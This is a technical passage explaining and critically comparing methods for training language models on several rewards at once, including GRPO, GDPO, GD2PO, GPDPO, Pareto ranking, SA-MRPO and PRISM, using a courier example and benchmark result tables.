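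Gupta and colleagues kept ordinary Q-learning for the individual learners because it can reuse old experience, and relied on the arbitrator to correct for the illusion of control. In the courier problem, the arbitrator can't fully correct for it. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, waiting scores $9(w_1 + w_2)$ and F scores $6(w_1 + w_2)$, so waiting beats F whatever the weights. The arbitrator can end the waiting only by giving one client more than nine times the other's weight, and then the courier takes A or B rather than F.

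Separate learners may also help an agent to explore. Dulberg and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity Benefits Reinforcement Learning Agents with Competing Homeostatic Drives*, studied agents that had to keep several variables near their targets, as an animal does with hunger and temperature. An agent with one Q-learner per variable needed less added randomness to explore, learned from less experience and coped better with unfamiliar disturbances than a single network trained on a combined reward. Both agents had the same targets, so the advantage seems to come from better learning rather than a different trade-off.

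### Group-relative training

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, or piece of text. A common way to train one is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The *advantage* of answer $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Because the answers provide their own standard of comparison, GRPO doesn't need the second network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

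Developers training with several rewards have mostly added them and computed one advantage from the total. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA pointed out that this can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If the answers have totals of 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better answer then meets both requirements instead of one.

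Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

Another of the paper's examples doesn't work. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward alone, but with equal weights each answer's two advantages add up to zero.

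It is also debatable how much the information GRPO loses matters. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that with summed rewards, an answer's advantage depends only on its total, whatever mixture of rewards produced it. But a designer who values the rewards equally, unit for unit, has no reason to treat two answers with equal totals differently. Within any one group, GDPO also gives equal advantages to answers with equal totals, but it computes those totals with different weights.

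The first problem, where totals of 1 and 2 look alike, does lose useful information. Not dividing by the standard deviation could fix it, but when Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task, the resulting model never produced the required format.

### What GDPO achieved

In the tool-calling task, the model received a reward from −3 to 3 for calling software functions correctly and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the right format. In the mathematics task, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows tool-calling results averaged over five training runs, as well as results on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition.

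| Model and test | Accuracy, summed rewards | Accuracy, GDPO | Second measure, summed rewards | Second measure, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% in correct format | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tool calling | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% in correct format | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
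| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% |

Every row is a move towards the Pareto front. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the last two gains in accuracy amount to less than one problem each, but the pattern mostly holds elsewhere. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons. It was at least as accurate in 11 of them and slightly less accurate in the other four.

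Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 55.4% of the AIME problems, but 85.6% of its answers were too long. Both training methods made the answers much shorter but slightly less accurate, which is a move along the Pareto front.

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO had the higher pass rate on all four benchmarks, and length barely changed. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers were less often too long. On the CodeContests benchmark, both methods passed 65.6% of tests, but GDPO had a lower bug rate (2.5% versus 3.9%) and a smaller share of over-long answers (15.8% versus 19.3%).

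### How normalisation changes the weights

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation has the same effect as changing its weight. The GDPO formula can be rewritten as

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\text{std}(r_k)}\,\big(r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)$$

so the effective weight on reward $k$ is $w_k / \text{std}(r_k)$. A reward that hardly varies within the group gets a large weight. For a yes-or-no reward, this happens when nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail.

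Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question. Seven are correct and short, eight are wrong and short, and one is correct but too long. Half the answers are correct, so the standard deviation of the correctness reward is about 0.52. All but one are short, so the standard deviation of the length reward is 0.25. With nominally equal weights, GDPO therefore gives brevity about twice as much weight as correctness. The long correct answer gets an advantage of −2.8, and each short wrong answer gets −0.7. With summed rewards, both get −0.9.

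GDPO thus discourages the one long answer most, even though it is correct. The designer may want this if long answers are expensive to generate, but nobody chose the rate at which GDPO trades correctness for brevity. That rate depends on how the model happened to answer this question, so it changes between questions and during training.

With this approach, the rewards' units no longer matter. If Client 2's rewards triple, their standard deviation triples too, and the advantages stay the same. GDPO assumes that one standard deviation of each reward is worth the same, instead of one unit of each.

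GDPO and summed rewards therefore have different effective weights even when they are compared at nominally equal ones. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward has a range of 6 and the format reward a range of 1, so plain addition heavily favours correctness. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call GDPO "a form of implicit reward weighting", and their tests fit this description. On tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO raised correct formatting from 64.4% to 93.8% and one measure of accuracy from 27.8% to 36.4%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, where both rewards come from similar reward models, it was no better than plain addition.

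This suggests that much of GDPO's benefit comes from correcting mismatched scales, which a careful designer might also do by hand. That probably isn't the whole explanation. In the mathematics task, both rewards run from 0 to 1, and GDPO still had better trade-offs when Liu and colleagues varied the weight on length for both methods.

### When one reward is much easier

In the mathematics task, the models learned to write short answers within about the first 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell as they did so. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they reduced the weight to 0.25.

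They say this happens because the model improves whichever reward is easier, almost regardless of the weights. Another possible reason is that one policy can be best for a whole range of weights, as F is for the courier, so even a perfect optimiser will often produce the same policy after a small change in them.

The remedy is to give the easy reward, for brevity, only when the answer also receives the hard one, for correctness. A short wrong answer then scores 0, a long correct one scores 1, and a short correct one scores 2. Strictly speaking, this replaces one of the reward sources, because the designer now rewards brevity only in correct answers.

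| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Summed rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Summed rewards, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the new reward moves the model along the Pareto front, raising accuracy by 4.6 points but producing many more long answers. The resulting model is still better than the original on both measures, which none of the other versions achieved. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect, as the share of long answers rose steadily when Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the new length reward.

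Ye and colleagues use a similar condition for image captions. They reward a caption for being accurate, complete and well written, but give the reward for good writing only if the caption's length is close enough to that of a reference caption. Captions must be neither too long nor too short, because a model can make them more complete by rambling and more accurate by including very little detail.

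Their method improved Qwen2.5-VL-3B on all three measures, moving it towards the Pareto front. Its score for correctness and completeness rose from 43.3 to 50.8, its score for how well the captions help to answer questions rose from 70.0 to 75.0, and its score for head-to-head preference rose from −34.0 to −3.8. An earlier model, CapRL-3B, scored 48.6, 82.6 and −50.6 on the same measures. The new model is at a different point along the front, since its captions are less useful for answering questions but score higher on preference.

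### Filtering and comparing answers

GDPO still adds the rewards' advantages, so an answer that is good by one reward and bad by another may end up with an advantage near zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, treat such answers as noise. The strict version of their filter drops every answer that is above the group's average for one reward and below it for another. A milder version drops an answer only if too much of its signal cancels, as measured by

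$$\frac{\big|\sum_k w_k A_{k,j}\big|}{\sum_k |w_k A_{k,j}|}$$

This ratio is 1 when all the rewards agree and 0 when they cancel completely. The method also shrinks the update for each question in proportion to the share of answers dropped.

On tool calling, the strict filter raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points over the better of GRPO and GDPO on three models, with the length reward already at its maximum. These would be small moves towards the front, but the standard deviations across five runs were between 1.6 and 5 points, so they may be due to chance. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are a little more persuasive, because both scores mostly rose together. With Qwen2.5-7B on one set of prompts, helpfulness rose from 5.36 to 5.49 and harmlessness from 5.94 to 6.13. However, these scores came from the same reward models used in training, so they can't show whether people would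 agree.

Filtering can also discard useful information. Suppose a group contains routes A, B and F and the wasteful route that returns (9, 0). The average returns are 6.25 for Client 1 and 4 for Client 2. Each route is above one average and below the other, so the strict filter drops them all, even though A is plainly better than the wasteful route.

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers this kind of comparison. It keeps the filter but adds a term to the training objective for pairs in which one answer Pareto-dominates the other and the filter dropped at least one of them. The term makes the dominating answer more likely relative to the dominated one. In the example, the model would learn to prefer A to the wasteful route.

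They first checked what the filter drops. With two rewards, 23% of the dropped answers contained exactly the right tool calls, and 88% dominated another answer in the group or were dominated by one. Whether the filter dropped an answer also depended on the other answers in its group. Enlarging the group from 4 to 64 answers reversed the decision for 16% of answers with two rewards and 27% with three.

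In theory, dominance is a good training signal because shifting probability from a dominated answer to the one that dominates it can't lower any source's expected reward on that question. The shift could still lower rewards on other questions, because all questions share the same network. Dominance gives a direction towards the Pareto front but doesn't determine which point on the front to aim for.

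The measured gains are modest. With two rewards, the new method raised accuracy over filtering alone from 62.5% to 65.0% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 64.7% to 66.0% on Qwen3-4B, and the length reward also rose slightly. Each figure comes from one evaluation of one selected training run on 597 questions. On the larger model, plain GDPO scored 65.5%, only three questions behind the new method. One further test supports the use of dominance. When Xu and colleagues ordered pairs by total reward instead, accuracy on the smaller model fell to 61.8%, below the 62.5% from filtering alone.

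Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on dominance in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*. They train models to answer questions correctly with few calls to outside tools. In the first stage, the reward grows when a result enlarges the hypervolume of the results found so far. In the second, they rank the answers in each group. Undominated answers rank first, answers dominated only by first-ranked ones rank second, and so on. A better rank always means a larger advantage, and a weighted sum decides only between answers of the same rank.

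On the MATH500 benchmark, their 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 80.0% of questions correctly, with 0.9 tool calls per question. A model trained for accuracy alone scored 77.8% with 2.1 calls, and one whose reward also counted calls scored 74.0% with 1.3. This is a clear move towards the Pareto front, probably because many of the calls were useless, so accuracy and fewer calls conflicted less than they seemed to.

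The better argument for Li and colleagues' method is that ranking improves learning. They justify it partly by the objection that weighted sums miss some points on the front, but that objection has little force here because a language model chooses its words at random. Training still hadn't reached the front. With perfect optimisation, more weight on a reward never lowers its return, but moving the weight on accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 78.7% and raised the number of calls from 0.9 to 1.1.

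### Reducing the weight of a satisfied reward

GDPO gives a large effective weight to a reward that nearly every answer already earns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, counteract this. Let $s_k$ be the average of reward $k$ over the batch, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each weight in GDPO by

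$$(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours unfinished goals; it is not a discount factor. At $\gamma = 0$, the method is the same as GDPO.

The table shows the advantages that several methods compute for the group of 16 answers described above, treating that group as the whole batch. The values are taken before the final rescaling, so the comparisons that matter are within each row.

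| Method | Correct and short (7 answers) | Correct but too long (1 answer) | Wrong but short (8 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| GDPO | 1.2 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 2.1 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| GD2PO, strict filter | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

All the methods favour the answers that are both correct and short. They differ on the long correct answer, which GDPO strongly discourages and SA-MRPO slightly encourages. The rewards are the same for every method, so these differences come entirely from how each method trades one reward for the other.

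As expected, SA-MRPO mostly moves models along the front. It was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, but produced more over-long answers in 10 of them. In a second experiment, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, and the average answer grew from 333 tokens to 459. In programming, pass rates rose on three of four benchmarks, but the programs also had more bugs on two of those three.

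Wang and colleagues also tested SAW, which sets the weights by how much each reward varies. This comparison is more informative because the two methods' answers had almost the same average length, 856 tokens for SA-MRPO and 855 for SAW. SA-MRPO was right 49.9% of the time and SAW 47.4%. That would be a move towards the Pareto front, but each method had only two or three training runs, and the standard deviations between runs were about 2 points. SA-MRPO also did slightly better than the untrained model, which scored 47.8% with answers of 2,212 tokens.

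The same experiment provides an outside check on the filter. GD2PO scored 39.5% with 478 tokens and GDPO scored 42.6% with 487, so filtering lowered accuracy by about three points here and barely reduced length. Summed rewards did worse than GDPO on both measures, scoring 33.2% with 834 tokens.

Once SA-MRPO has shrunk the weight of a satisfied reward, that reward can fall, though its weight then rises again. A reward may also stay low because it can't be improved, in which case it keeps a large weight with no benefit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and found that the method is sensitive to errors in the rewards.

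### Combining policies

The last option is to train a separate policy on each reward and then combine the policies. In 2023, *Rewarded Soups* and *Personalized Soups* did this by training a copy of a language model for each reward and averaging the copies' parameters. Changing the proportions in the average gave different trade-offs without further training. Newer work often combines the models' outputs instead.

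Liang and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and a "negative" policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. To choose the next token, the model adds the reward policies' scores for each token, with adjustable weights, and subtracts a small multiple of the negative policy's score.

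Adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, which favours options to which no policy gives a very low probability. Suppose each of the courier's clients has its own policy, which chooses among routes A, B and F with probability proportional to $e^{J/2}$, where $J$ is that client's return. Client 1's policy takes A 88% of the time, F 12% and B almost never. Client 2's policy has the same probabilities with A and B swapped. Choosing between the policies by coin toss gives F 12% of the time, but multiplying their probabilities with equal weights gives F 45% of the time.

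Liang and colleagues present this as an alternative to mixing rewards, but in their own theory the two largely coincide. Let $\mu$ be the model before an update. The ideal policy for reward $R_k$, if it must stay close to $\mu$, is proportional to $\mu\, e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\eta$ sets how far it may move. If the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, then

$$\prod_k \big(\mu\, e^{\eta R_k}\big)^{\alpha_k} = \mu\, e^{\eta \sum_k \alpha_k R_k}$$

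The right-hand side is the ideal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, so any benefit not due to the negative policy must come from easier training or from being able to change the weights later. The equation holds only for whole answers, so adding scores one token at a time is an approximation. It ignores how much the policies' distributions over the rest of the answer overlap.

Training may well be easier. Liang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to answer science questions in a set format. On GPQA, a very hard question set, PRISM reached 33.0% accuracy and 81.3% correct formatting, compared with 28.3% and 26.3% for GDPO. PRISM also scored higher on both measures on the easier ScienceQA. With Qwen2.5-3B the differences were much smaller, and on ScienceQA the change was partly along the Pareto front, since accuracy rose from 82.8% to 84.1% but correct formatting fell from 99.8%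 to 99.0%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM scored higher than the other methods on both rewards in all three sets of prompts.

Changing the weights after training moved the model along the Pareto front as intended. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, correctness, format and reasoning length were each highest when given the largest weight. The method needs extra computation because, with three rewards, the model has to evaluate four policies for every token, although it can do so in parallel.

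PRISM may also lead partly because it learns faster. In the tool-calling experiments, it came close to its best performance after about 3,000 training steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. Liang and colleagues stopped every method at 6,000 steps when they compared different numbers of rewards, so their results can't show how much of the gap would have remained if the other methods had finished learning.
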